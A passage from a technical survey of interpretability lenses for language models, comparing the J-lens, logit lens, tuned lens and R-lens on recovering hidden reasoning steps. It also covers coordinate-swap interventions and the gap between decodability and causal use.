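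| Kind of prompt | Example | Word to find | J-lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | the colour of the planet fourth from the Sun | *Mars* | modest |
| Association | a woman can't buy groceries without strangers pointing their phones | *fame* | modest |
| Multilingual | the opposite of *grande*, asked in Spanish | *small* | substantial |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 | *21*, *42* | substantial |
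| Poetry | a couplet whose first line ends in *fog* | *dog* | substantial |
| Typo | a reservation at a "resturant" | *restaurant* | substantial |

Leaving out words that appear in the prompt is important because mentioning a concept can be enough to bring it into the J-lens's readouts. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, this happened on most trials, even when nothing in the prompt asked the model to think about the concept.

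### Pass@k

A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the fraction of concepts that the lens recovers at k. Suppose there are four prompts, each with one hidden concept, and the best ranks that a lens gives these concepts are 1, 3, 10 and 400. Then pass@1 is 0.25, pass@5 is 0.5 and pass@10 is 0.75.

To get a single score, Gurnee and colleagues plot pass@k against the logarithm of k and take the area under the curve, scaled to give 1 to a lens that always ranks the word first. If the curve ends at k = 100, a word whose best rank is r contributes 1 − log r / log 100, or nothing if r is above 100. The four words contribute 1, 0.76, 0.5 and 0, so the lens scores their average, 0.57. On this scale, moving a word from 10th place to 1st raises the score as much as moving it from 100th to 10th.

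Scoring a lens by its best layer gives it more chances to succeed by luck, but this effect is small. If a lens ranked a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at random at each of 25 layers, a given word would reach the top ten in at least one layer about 0.5 percent of the time. The more important effect is that the score ignores depth. On the planet prompt, the logit lens shows *Mars* only in the upper part of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but still gets full credit. This may be one reason the J-lens's lead on multihop prompts is modest.

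### Finding the step and predicting the output

The tuned lens scored below both other lenses. It recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts because it tends to show the next token, which at those positions is only a period or a newline.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as skipping ahead. Because it is trained to match the final output, it learns to infer from early signals what kind of token will come next, and then gives the most likely token of that kind at every layer. It gives *red* on the planet prompt, the next letter on a prompt containing a fluorescent protein's sequence, and whitespace on a rhyming couplet. *Mars* did appear in its readouts for the planet prompt at some layers, but ranked below guesses at the output.

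The order reverses when we score the lenses by agreement with the model's own next-token prediction, where the tuned lens is best and the J-lens worst. The two results are compatible because a lens can rank only one token first. A lens that perfectly reproduced the final output at every layer would rank *Mars* wherever the output does, which might be very low.

For larger k, the two aims need not conflict, because a list with *red* first and *Mars* fourth would do well on both. The tuned lens's poor results therefore come partly from what it learned to do, not only from the scoring.

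The scores also cover only single-token words. A further 126 multihop prompts had hidden concepts one to four tokens long, and the J-lens placed the longer concepts in its top ten much less often than the shorter ones. Averaging its scores over a word's tokens did not help. The template lens, which has one direction for each whole word, did about equally well at every length.

### How much comes from later tokens

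Versions of the J-lens that count only effects on the current position barely beat the logit lens. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda concludes from this that most of the J-lens's measured lead comes from counting effects on later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues instead emphasize that the same set of variants is fairly consistent.

The poetry results fit Nanda's explanation. In those tests, the lens has to find the planned rhyme, which the model will write at the end of the next line, so a lens that takes later tokens into account has an advantage. Finding *dog* therefore partly means predicting the output early. *Mars* is a better example of a step that the model never writes down, and the J-lens's lead is smaller on multihop prompts.

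A state's effect on later tokens can be weak and still matter. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, reports that in six open models at most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect reached even the next token, and only 3 to 6 percent did at the deepest layers. But a position in a 128-token sequence has 63.5 later positions on average, and many weak effects in the same direction can together exceed a single strong one. Elie's figures are provisional, because an AI agent ran most of these experiments and Elie disclaims expertise in the field.

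Nanda also points out that the score may understate the single-position version's advantage. The Anthropic researchers report that its readouts are better than the logit lens's at earlier layers. Hidden concepts are often still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well, so a score based on the best layer would not reflect this difference.

### Arithmetic in order

A calculation with several steps allows a stricter test, because the steps should appear in order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly with 49. The intermediate values are 21 and 42.

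In the first third of the network, the J-lens ranked none of the three numbers highly. All three then rose together, which may reflect only a shift in the state towards numbers in general. Their ranks separated at about 71 percent of the model's depth. 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

The researchers checked these depths with a method that does not use the lens. They averaged the model's states over many prompts in which the first intermediate value was some other number v, and subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21. They added the difference to the state at one layer and let the model continue. If v is 30, the answer should become 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. Replacing the second intermediate value, 42, with 30 should give 30 + 7 = 37.

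| Value replaced | Depth at which the J-lens ranks it first | Depth at which replacing it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | about 71% | about 71% |
| 42 | about 79% | about 79% |
| 49 | final layers | last few layers |

Replacing 21 had no effect at earlier or later layers. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence because the averaging procedure did not have to match the lens. Nanda found it persuasive for this reason, but noted that the researchers sampled only some of the layers, so the steps may be less sharply separated than they look. The experiment shows that the state at about 71 percent depth contains the first sum in a form that later layers use. But the difference between two averages may contain much more than the lens direction for 21.

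A related analysis of Sonnet 4.5 shows a weakness of choosing the words in advance. Gurnee and colleagues broke each state down into a small set of J-lens directions, chosen to fit it best. The values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in order again, and so did *doubled*, which suggests that the model had merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation. The number 2 itself never appeared. A test for *2* would therefore have failed, and few people would have thought to look for *doubled*.

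### Earlier and cleaner readouts

The R-lens's developers compared it with the J-lens on five of the six kinds of prompt, leaving out order of operations. They calculated pass@10 at each layer and then averaged across layers, so a lens scores higher if it shows the word early and keeps showing it. They tested dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest model of each type, but it did better on all the others, and its lead grew with model size. The largest model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, reports that some intermediate concepts appear earlier with the R-lens than with the J-lens.

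Some of the differences were large. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed *Japan* at the word *sushi* by layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked *against* first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it at that position.

The model has probably not begun to answer the question about sushi by layer 2. The word *sushi* suggests Japan in most contexts, and in a prompt that only briefly mentioned Albert Einstein, the R-lens showed *physicists* at around layers 6 to 17. As in Nanda's Michael Jordan example, the model may retrieve *Japan* whenever it reads *sushi*, in case it is useful later. Asking about the price of sushi instead would show how much the readout depends on the question.

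Ayonrinde and Lindsey report more reliable results for the J++ lens, but the improvement may come partly from filtering out spurious tokens, which would raise pass@k even without a better matrix. For example, if *Mars* is at rank 12 and six spurious tokens rank above it, removing them moves *Mars* to rank 6 and into the top ten. The filtered list is easier to read, but the lens has not extracted any more information from the model.

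### Results on other models

Nanda and two collaborators repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, with new prompts suited to a weaker model. The multilingual and typo results replicated. Scores on the association prompts were poor, but Nanda counts them as a success because each prompt accepted only one answer and relevant words ranked much higher than others. The multihop results were ambiguous, partly because pairs such as France and Paris are closely related in the model's coordinates. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda thinks the cause may be mistakes in the experiment or the model's weaker abilities. Poetry and order of operations were two of the sets on which the J-lens had a substantial lead in Claude, so it is uncertain how far that lead extends to other models.

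The difference between the lenses also depends on the architecture. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies both to models that run the same layers repeatedly. One prompt told the model to think of a sport without naming it. At a middle layer of one model, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word, though weakly. These readouts were chosen to illustrate each model's pattern, so they don't indicate how often each lens succeeds.

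The clearest negative result is still the attempted replication on GPT-2. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model and better at only 1 of 23 layers of the medium one. At that layer, the two lenses' ranks were 221 and 220, effectively a tie.

Too little data is an unlikely explanation. Refitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens beat both other lenses at finding hidden steps even when fitted on as few as 10 sequences. Noise from the start of each sequence explains more. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the J-lens's typical rank at early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, although the logit lens still did much better. On Sonnet 4.5, doing so made no meaningful difference.

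The replication mainly measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst on this kind of test. The replication did not test whether either lens could find a hidden step.

The stronger challenge comes from its second measure, how well each lens predicts the next five tokens of the text. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on all five. On the small model the gap was 8 to 9 nats, so the logit lens typically gave the correct token thousands of times more probability. On the medium model the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth.

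There are three reasons not to treat this result as decisive. A lens can rank tokens sensibly and still score badly on this test if its probabilities are too concentrated or too spread out, and the J-lens does not calibrate them. The next few tokens of ordinary text are often commas and words such as *the*, which carry little information about a hidden concept. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Even so, the result counts against assuming the J-lens is better on every model. The most useful follow-up would be a pass@k test on questions GPT-2 can answer.

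### Common words

The GPT-2 replication also showed how a lens can score well without reading much from the state. Keeping only the largest 1 percent of the entries in the J-lens's matrix moved the J-lens ahead at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all generic filler such as commas and spaces.

On Wikipedia text, a lens that printed the ten most frequent tokens for every prompt would include the correct next token about a quarter of the time. GPT-2's output step also adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the state contains, and this amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing it worsened the logit lens's rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The J-lens was still behind at all 11 layers, so frequency inflated both lenses' scores but did not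 explain the difference between them.

The same bias can affect tests for hidden steps, because it favors common words such as *big* over rare ones. One control is to score each readout against the hidden word from a different prompt. A lens that printed the same list for every prompt would get the same average score with the hidden words shuffled, so only the improvement over the shuffled score is evidence that the lens reads something specific to the prompt.

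In a related control, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to evaluate 3² − 2 mentally while copying an unrelated sentence. The J-lens showed *nine* and then *seven* during the copying. Across many trials of this kind, the target almost never appeared when the prompt gave no such instruction, and a general bias toward common words can't explain that difference.

### What a correct readout leaves open

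Even a perfect pass@k score would show only that the hidden concept can be decoded. A lens could rank *Mars* first on every planet prompt by reading a copy of the concept that the model never uses, as with the logit lens on the three-number network.

Shuffling the hidden words can reveal that a lens returns a fixed list, and changing the question can show whether *Japan* appears only because the prompt mentions sushi, but neither control would reveal that the lens is reading a copy the model does not use. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about their own scores, noting that a lens that shows a concept may not have found the direction that the model computes with.

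## Changing what the lens reads and watching the answer

To test whether a model uses the direction that a lens reads as a word, researchers change the model's state along that direction, run the remaining layers, and check whether the answer changes as they would expect from that word.

### Two earlier tests

Belrose and colleagues included a test of this kind when they introduced the tuned lens in 2023. They reasoned that if the lens relies heavily on a direction in the residual stream, removing that direction should also have a large effect on the model. To find such directions, they developed causal basis extraction, which searches for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, measured by average KL divergence, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. To remove a direction, they set the state's component along it to its average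 over the dataset rather than to zero.

They then removed each direction from the state at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and ran the rest of the model. Directions with a larger effect on the lens tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. A direction would have had those effects if it held a spare copy that the lens reads and the model doesn't use, like a in the (a, 0, b) network.

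Another experiment, on Pythia 160M, tested whether changing the state shifts a lens's readout and the model's output in the same way. The researchers replaced the part of the state along the lens's ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. The two shifts were more alike at later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

This is good evidence that the tuned lens mostly relies on directions that matter to the model. But the directions aren't labelled with words, because the search selects them by the size of their effect. The tuned lens also tends to show the model's final output early, so the directions it depends on most may carry the answer rather than the steps towards it.

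Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, edited a named intermediate concept instead. In one of their examples, the model has to name the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia. The intermediate concept is association football, and the answer is England. In Llama 2 7B, the logit lens's probability for the intermediate concept peaked, on average, at an earlier layer than its probability for the answer. They then altered the state at one layer so that the lens would give the intermediate concept's tokens the lowest score in the vocabulary, while changing the other scores as little as possible. This lowered the probability of the correct answer.

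The edit could not perfectly isolate the scores it targeted, because the logit lens computes 32,000 scores from a state of 4,096 numbers. Lowering a few scores generally moves others too, possibly including the score for *England*. Even a deletion without these side effects would test only the weak prediction that the correct answer should become less likely, and many kinds of damage would have the same effect.

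The model's mistakes gave some further support. When asked for the capital of the country where the song "Work from Home" originated, Llama 2 answered Los Angeles or New York. The logit lens did not show the United States until the last layer, which was too late for the model to look up a capital.

### How the coordinate swap works

Replacing a concept allows a more specific prediction than deleting it. If a model uses *spider* to work out a number of legs, then replacing *spider* with *ant* should produce 6, not just make 8 less likely. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues do this with a coordinate swap, which exchanges the amounts of two lens directions in a state h and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Write v_s for the direction of the original concept (the source) and v_t for the direction of its replacement (the target).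 The swap has four steps:

1. Put the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix, V = [v_s v_t].
2. Compute c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. The two entries of c are the amounts of v_s and v_t whose combination comes closest to h.
3. Exchange the two entries of c to get c′.
4. Write the difference back into the state: h_new = h + V(c′ − c).

Suppose the direction for *spider* is (1, 0, 0), the direction for *ant* is (1, 1, 0), and the state is (5, 1, 7). The state equals 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 7), so c is (4, 1). Exchanging the entries gives (1, 4), which removes three units of *spider* and adds three of *ant*. This adds (0, 3, 0) to the state, making it (5, 4, 7). The third entry, which might encode what the question asks for, is still 7.

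The pseudoinverse matters because lens directions overlap. The state's dot product is 5 with the *spider* direction and 6 with the *ant* direction, but most of the dot product for *ant* comes from the coordinate that the two directions share. The larger number therefore doesn't show that the state contains more *ant* than *spider*.

Researchers can also multiply the difference by a strength, α. With α = 2, the new state in the example is (5, 7, 7), which contains 7 units of *ant* and −2 units of *spider*.

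Gurnee and colleagues apply the swap at every token position and across a range of layers. An edit at a single point may not last, because later layers can rebuild the original concept from what the edit left unchanged. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* describes a clear case in Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. Each pass tended to reconstruct the original content, so an edit worked only if the researchers kept applying it through all remaining passes.

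### Legs, rhymes and antonyms

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens directions for *spider* and *ant*, the answer became 6. The J-lens direction for *ant* makes the word *ant* more likely by construction, so an answer of *ant* would not have been surprising. The change to 6 is informative because the model had to get from an animal to a number. It also counts against the idea that *webs* raises *spider* and *eight* separately, since the swap would then have left the answer at 8.

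The second example concerns a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed *fight* at the start of the next line, and Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping *fight* for *light* made the line end in "morning light", so it also changed the word before the rhyme. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda takes this as a sign that the model works out which word would naturally lead up to the planned one. But *morning* and *light* often occur together, so the direction for *light* might also favour *morning* without any planning. Planning is still the more likely explanation, because *fight* appeared in the readout before the line began.

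The third example concerns whether multilingual models use English internally. Given a Chinese prompt for the antonym of 小 (small), Sonnet 4.5 answered 大 (big). The J-lens showed *big* and *bigger* in the middle layers. Swapping these for *long* and *longer* changed the answer to 长 (long).

The swap shows that directions for English words can control a Chinese answer. It is weaker evidence that the model works in English. Nanda expects the directions for an English word and its translation to overlap considerably. If they do, swapping the English pair also partly swaps the Chinese pair.

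Nanda found another case especially convincing. The prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then asked the model to consider whether to repeat or switch, and to reply with one letter. At the full stop ending the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as *repeat* in the happy version and *switch* in the sad one. Swapping the directions for these words reversed the model's choice in both versions. The next token at that position has nothing to do with repeating or switching, so the readout is hard to explain as a prediction of the output.

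### How often swaps succeed

Gurnee and colleagues tested the method more systematically on 50 two-hop factual questions, replacing each true intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. A swap counted as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top token. Swaps succeeded on 54 percent of the questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 percentage points, so the gap between Haiku and the larger models could be chance. But a random disturbance would rarely produce the one answer that fits the replacement, so chance cannot explain the overall success rate.

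A further test applied the same swap to different questions. After *France* and *China* were exchanged, the model gave China's answers to questions about France: Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. The full test covered four kinds of argument (countries, months, animals and number words), each with four arguments and four questions. Four arguments give 12 ordered pairs, so the 16 questions produced 192 trials. The swap succeeded in 76 trials, or 40 percent, and doubling its strength raised this to 101, or 53 percent.

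Success rates differed widely between categories. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, mostly months.

In most of the failures, the model still gave the correct answer for the original argument, but the answer for the replacement often appeared further down the list. This suggests that the edit pushed the model toward the new answer, but not far enough. Failures were also concentrated where the original word's lens direction was only weakly present in the state. We should expect this because the edit exchanges the amounts of the two directions, and if a state contains 0.2 units of one and 0.1 of the other, exchanging them changes almost nothing.

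Number words had the weakest presence of all. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers without using these directions, or that its working representation of a number may not line up with the direction for that number's token. The swap cannot distinguish these possibilities. In this test, the original argument, unlike *spider*, also appears in the prompt, so the model may be able to get it from the text by a route the swap does not affect.

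J-lens swaps can also fail when a concept's name spans several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and it answered Russian. Swapping the J-lens directions for *tch* and *beeth*, the first pieces of *Tchaikovsky* and *Beethoven*, did not change the answer. The template lens has a direction for each whole name, and swapping those changed the answer to German. The reverse swap also worked on a question about Beethoven. Across 112 pairs, the J-lens did much worse on longer names, while the template lens's success rate did not fall.

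For these reasons, a failed swap is only weak evidence that a model does not use a concept. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports a case in which removing one lens direction appeared to have no effect, but removing ten had an effect. Still, models seem to perform some tasks without using the directions a lens finds.

### Does the swapped direction already contain the answer?

The main rival explanation for a successful swap is that the swap changes the answer directly. Suppose the direction for *spider* contains a little of the direction for 8, and the direction for *ant* contains a little of the direction for 6. If each overlap is 0.2, replacing 10 units of *spider* with 10 units of *ant* also removes 2 units of 8 and adds 2 units of 6. That might change the answer even if no layer looks up the number of legs.

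Nanda describes a more plausible version, using a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The direction for *Paris* might be roughly the sum of a "Frenchness" direction and a direction for capital cities, and the direction for *France* the sum of Frenchness and a direction for countries. The model could compute separately that champagne is French and that the answer should be a capital, then add the two directions. Swapping the *France* direction for the *China* direction would replace Frenchness with its Chinese equivalent and produce *Beijing*, without the model ever deriving the capital from the country.

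Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing the effects of swapping the intermediate concepts and swapping the answers at different depths. If *spider* works only because it contains some of 8, then swapping 8 for 6 should work at the same depth or earlier, since it makes the same change more directly. Instead, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. In the layers between, swapping the answers had much less effect, so a small amount of the answer in the intermediate concept's direction is unlikely to explain the result.

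Nanda considers the timing good evidence against both versions of the rival explanation, because *France* and *Paris* should be about equally effective if both work through Frenchness. But the comparison covers only successful swaps on Sonnet 4.5, and a median is weak evidence about any single question. Some of those successes could still depend on a direct link between the two words.

The result also did not carry over to Qwen 3.6 27B, which Nanda and two collaborators tested. Swapping the intermediate concept at first seemed to have a weak but real effect on two-hop questions, but closer examination showed that swapping the answer always did better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the Qwen results are compatible with the rival explanation. The swaps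 for multilingual prompts did replicate.

Arithmetic in Claude provides a different kind of control, because the same number can play different roles. While Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues put 63 in place of each intermediate value in turn:

| Value replaced | Replacement | Calculation that remains | Answer that became most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
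| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |

If the direction for 63 simply contained an answer, it should have favoured the same answer both times. Replacing *doubled* with *tripled* also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. These results come from a single prompt, but a direct link between each direction and its answer would have to be very elaborate to produce them.

### Splitting a concept vector

The swaps described so far use J-lens directions both to find a concept and to edit it, so they don't show whether the model mainly uses those directions or some other representation of the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. For example, they built the China vector by averaging the model's states over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracting the average over all the intermediate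 concepts. Varying the questions makes the vector less likely to contain the answer to any one of them.

They split each vector into two parts: a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions with positive weights, chosen to match the vector as closely as possible, and the remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance. They then repeated the swap on 90 two-hop questions, exchanging one part at a time.

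| What the swap exchanges | New answer fits the replacement |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Lens part of the concept vectors | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens amounts held at their normal values | 6% |

The remainder is much larger but had less than half the effect. Some of that effect could be indirect, since later layers might read the new concept from the remainder and write it back along the lens directions. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant lens amounts at their values from an unedited run, the success rate fell from 28 to 6 percent.

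This is strong evidence that the small part of the state along lens directions has an outsized influence on the answer. It is less clear that the remainder has almost none. Holding the lens amounts fixed stops the new concept from returning, but it also keeps the original concept at full strength throughout the run. The 6 percent therefore shows which part has more influence when the two represent different concepts. In an ordinary run they represent the same concept, and the remainder might still contribute to the answer.

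The lens part for China combines 25 directions and could include related words such as *Chinese* or *Beijing*, so this experiment does not replace the timing control.

A similar split gave a larger gap when the model only had to report a concept. Gurnee and colleagues told it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Here they counted a swap as successful if the replacement reached the top five tokens. Swapping J-lens directions succeeded in 88 percent of trials, swapping the lens part of a separately derived vector in 59 percent, and swapping the remainder in 5 percent. The larger gap is expected, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The two-hop questions are a harder test because the model never says the intermediate concept.

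### Which lens finds directions that matter?

On the (a, 0, b) network, the coordinate swap using the logit lens's directions for *yes* and *no* reverses a, which has no effect on the answer. The same swap using the J-lens's directions reverses b and changes the answer.

The J-lens also has the larger effect in Claude, though the difference is smaller. Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept on multihop questions and measured how much the model's output changed. Removing the J-lens direction caused about twice as much KL divergence as removing the logit or tuned lens direction. Swaps along J-lens directions also changed the answer to the predicted one substantially more often in all three Claude models.

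Interventions using the two lenses can differ most in the earlier layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens and logit lens directions for the same token are almost at right angles. Their average cosine rises to about 0.7 by 58 percent of the model's depth and approaches 1 in the final layers, so an intervention late in the network makes nearly the same edit with either lens.

The survey by Barez and colleagues overstates how far the logit and tuned lenses differ from the J-lens when it describes usefulness for intervention as "largely absent" from them. An effect half as large as the J-lens's is still an effect, and Li and colleagues lowered the probability of correct answers by editing what the logit lens reads.

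The R-lens may do better still. Its developers took 30 multihop questions and removed the intermediate concept's direction from the state at the second-to-last token, then sampled eight answers to each question. On nearly all the models they tested, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit lens directions. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the removal covered only the first half of the layers.

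Removing a direction takes away everything the state contains along it, so a direction that overlaps more with the state produces a larger edit. A larger drop in accuracy might then reflect more general damage rather than a better match to the concept. Swaps mostly avoid this problem because a swap succeeds only if the model gives a particular new answer, which general damage seldom causes. Repeating the R-lens comparison with swaps would show whether its directions are also better at changing the answer to match a replacement concept.

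### One variable, not the circuit

When a swap succeeds and the controls hold, it shows that the answer to that prompt depends on how much of each of the two directions is present, as their words would lead us to expect. If swapping in *ant* produces 6, the model is using the kind of animal to find the number of legs. This meets the definition of causal use, which a readout alone cannot meet. The model may still have other ways to reach the answer, and an edit can push a state outside the range the model normally produces.

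It also doesn't show how the model arrived at *spider*, or which components turn an animal into a number. Nanda distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding the algorithm that connects them, and places the J-lens firmly in the first category. Researchers can use the lens to infer parts of the algorithm only indirectly, from the order in which variables appear and what happens when they are changed.

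The arithmetic prompt shows how much this can leave out. Gurnee and colleagues graphed how J-lens directions at one layer influence those at the next for the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The value 21 appeared in the graph already computed, with some input from a direction for *seventeen* and from unnamed parts of the state at the token 17, but none from the 4. Swapping the directions for 17 or 4 had essentially no effect on the answer. They conclude that the first addition takes place outside the lens directions. Most of the influence on the final output in their graph also passed through unnamed parts of the state. The swap of 21 for 63 therefore shows that later layers double the value at that step and add 7, but not how the model added 4 and 17.

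Finding which components produce or use the intermediate concept requires intervening on the components themselves. Li and colleagues ran the model on a two-hop question and replaced the output of one block at a time with that block's output on the direct question, which names the concept, such as association football, instead of describing it. Replacing the output of attention blocks around layers 18 and 19 did the most to restore the correct answer. This narrows down where the model produces or uses the concept, but explaining how would require working out what each attention head in those blocks reads and writes.

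## Cases where reading and use come apart

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can find in its activations. The method removes the property and measures how the model's behaviour changes. To remove part of speech, for example, researchers train a linear probe to predict it, delete the directions the probe relies on, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until linear probes do no better than guessing. If the model still predicts missing words as well as before, it was probably not relying on part of speech in any form a linear probe can find.

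*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main finding that how well a probe recovers a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on it. The paper also cites two requirements from later work. The removal must be complete, because a model may rely on whatever remains, and it must be selective, because removing unrelated content can damage the model and make an unused property look important.

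Researchers have reported cases where a reading method recovers information that a trained model does not use, or misses information that it does use. A poor reading method or a weak intervention can produce the same results, so each case needs to be checked for this.

### The word *Spanish* in four kinds of task

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude passages whose language is obvious but never named. Claude had to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. On a Spanish passage, the researchers then swapped the J-lens directions for *Spanish* and *French* at the question's tokens.

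| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

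The name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four kinds of task. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when the model had to name the language or reason from it. It made little difference when the model had to continue the passage or detect a foreign sentence.

A failed swap is weak evidence on its own, but here the same edit changed the other answers, so it was large enough to have an effect. Whether a model uses a direction therefore depends on the task as well as the direction, and a readout of *Spanish* looks the same whether or not the model uses the direction.

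The result is narrower than the table suggests, because the experiment swapped the *Spanish* direction only at the question's tokens. The model can still attend to the passage's tokens when it writes the continuation or compares the French sentence with its neighbours. The experiment therefore shows that these two tasks do not depend on the direction at the question. Swapping it at the passage's tokens as well would show whether the tasks depend on it anywhere.

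The model also needs information about a language to continue in it. Since this task doesn't need the version the lens reads, the model must hold that information in some other form or place.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division when they deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text were nearly unaffected. Sonnet 4.5 also dropped well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries and analogies. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics held up much better when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, perhaps because the written steps replaced the deleted content.

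### Brackets

Nobody can list every place where Claude represents the language of the Spanish passage. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* uses a task in which the relevant quantities are known exactly. Small transformers learn sequences of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, so in the sequence ([{}]) it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting.

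The base models have two layers with one attention head each, and handle 20 types of bracket. They get at least 98 percent of closing brackets right even when the matching bracket is ten or more positions back. The study measured how well one can read each quantity and then intervened on it:

| Quantity | Evidence that it is decodable | Intervention | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | probe's correlation with the true value is 0.67 | delete the probe's direction | about 0 |
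| Distance | probe's correlation with the true value is 0.35 | delete two of the probe's directions | about 0 |
| Top of the stack | at least 98% of second-layer attention goes to it | block that attention link | 97 percentage points |

Blocking a random attention link caused a drop of only 1.4 points. Activation patching pointed to the same step. The researchers changed an opening bracket so that the model gave the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original state at the position where it had to answer. Restoring it before the second layer's attention fixed none of the answers, while restoring it afterwards fixed all of them. The later restoration was bound to work, because the model uses nothing from other positions after that step. The failure of the earlier one shows that the first layer had not brought the bracket's identity to the answer position.

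The case for attention is therefore strong, but the case that depth and distance go unused is weaker, partly because it is unclear whether distance can be decoded at all. The probe's estimates of distance correlated somewhat with the true values, but their errors were larger than those from always guessing the average.

The deletions may also have come too late to matter. The probes read the residual stream after the last layer. If the researchers deleted the directions there too, the attention step had already finished, and the deletions could affect only the output step.

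Another result suggests that the deletion test is insensitive. A probe also recovered the top bracket's identity from the residual stream every time, but deleting the corresponding direction had far less effect than blocking the attention link. The model certainly uses this information, which has to pass through the residual stream to reach the output. If deleting information the model needs has little effect, then finding no effect for depth or distance is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use them.

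An appendix supports this doubt. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, the share of attention on the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that the attention step probably uses the decodable structure. They removed 8 to 32 of the model's 64 dimensions, so a comparison with removing random directions would help rule out general damage to the model. Still, the model may well use depth or distance to find the right bracket and then no longer need either.

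### Probes for truth

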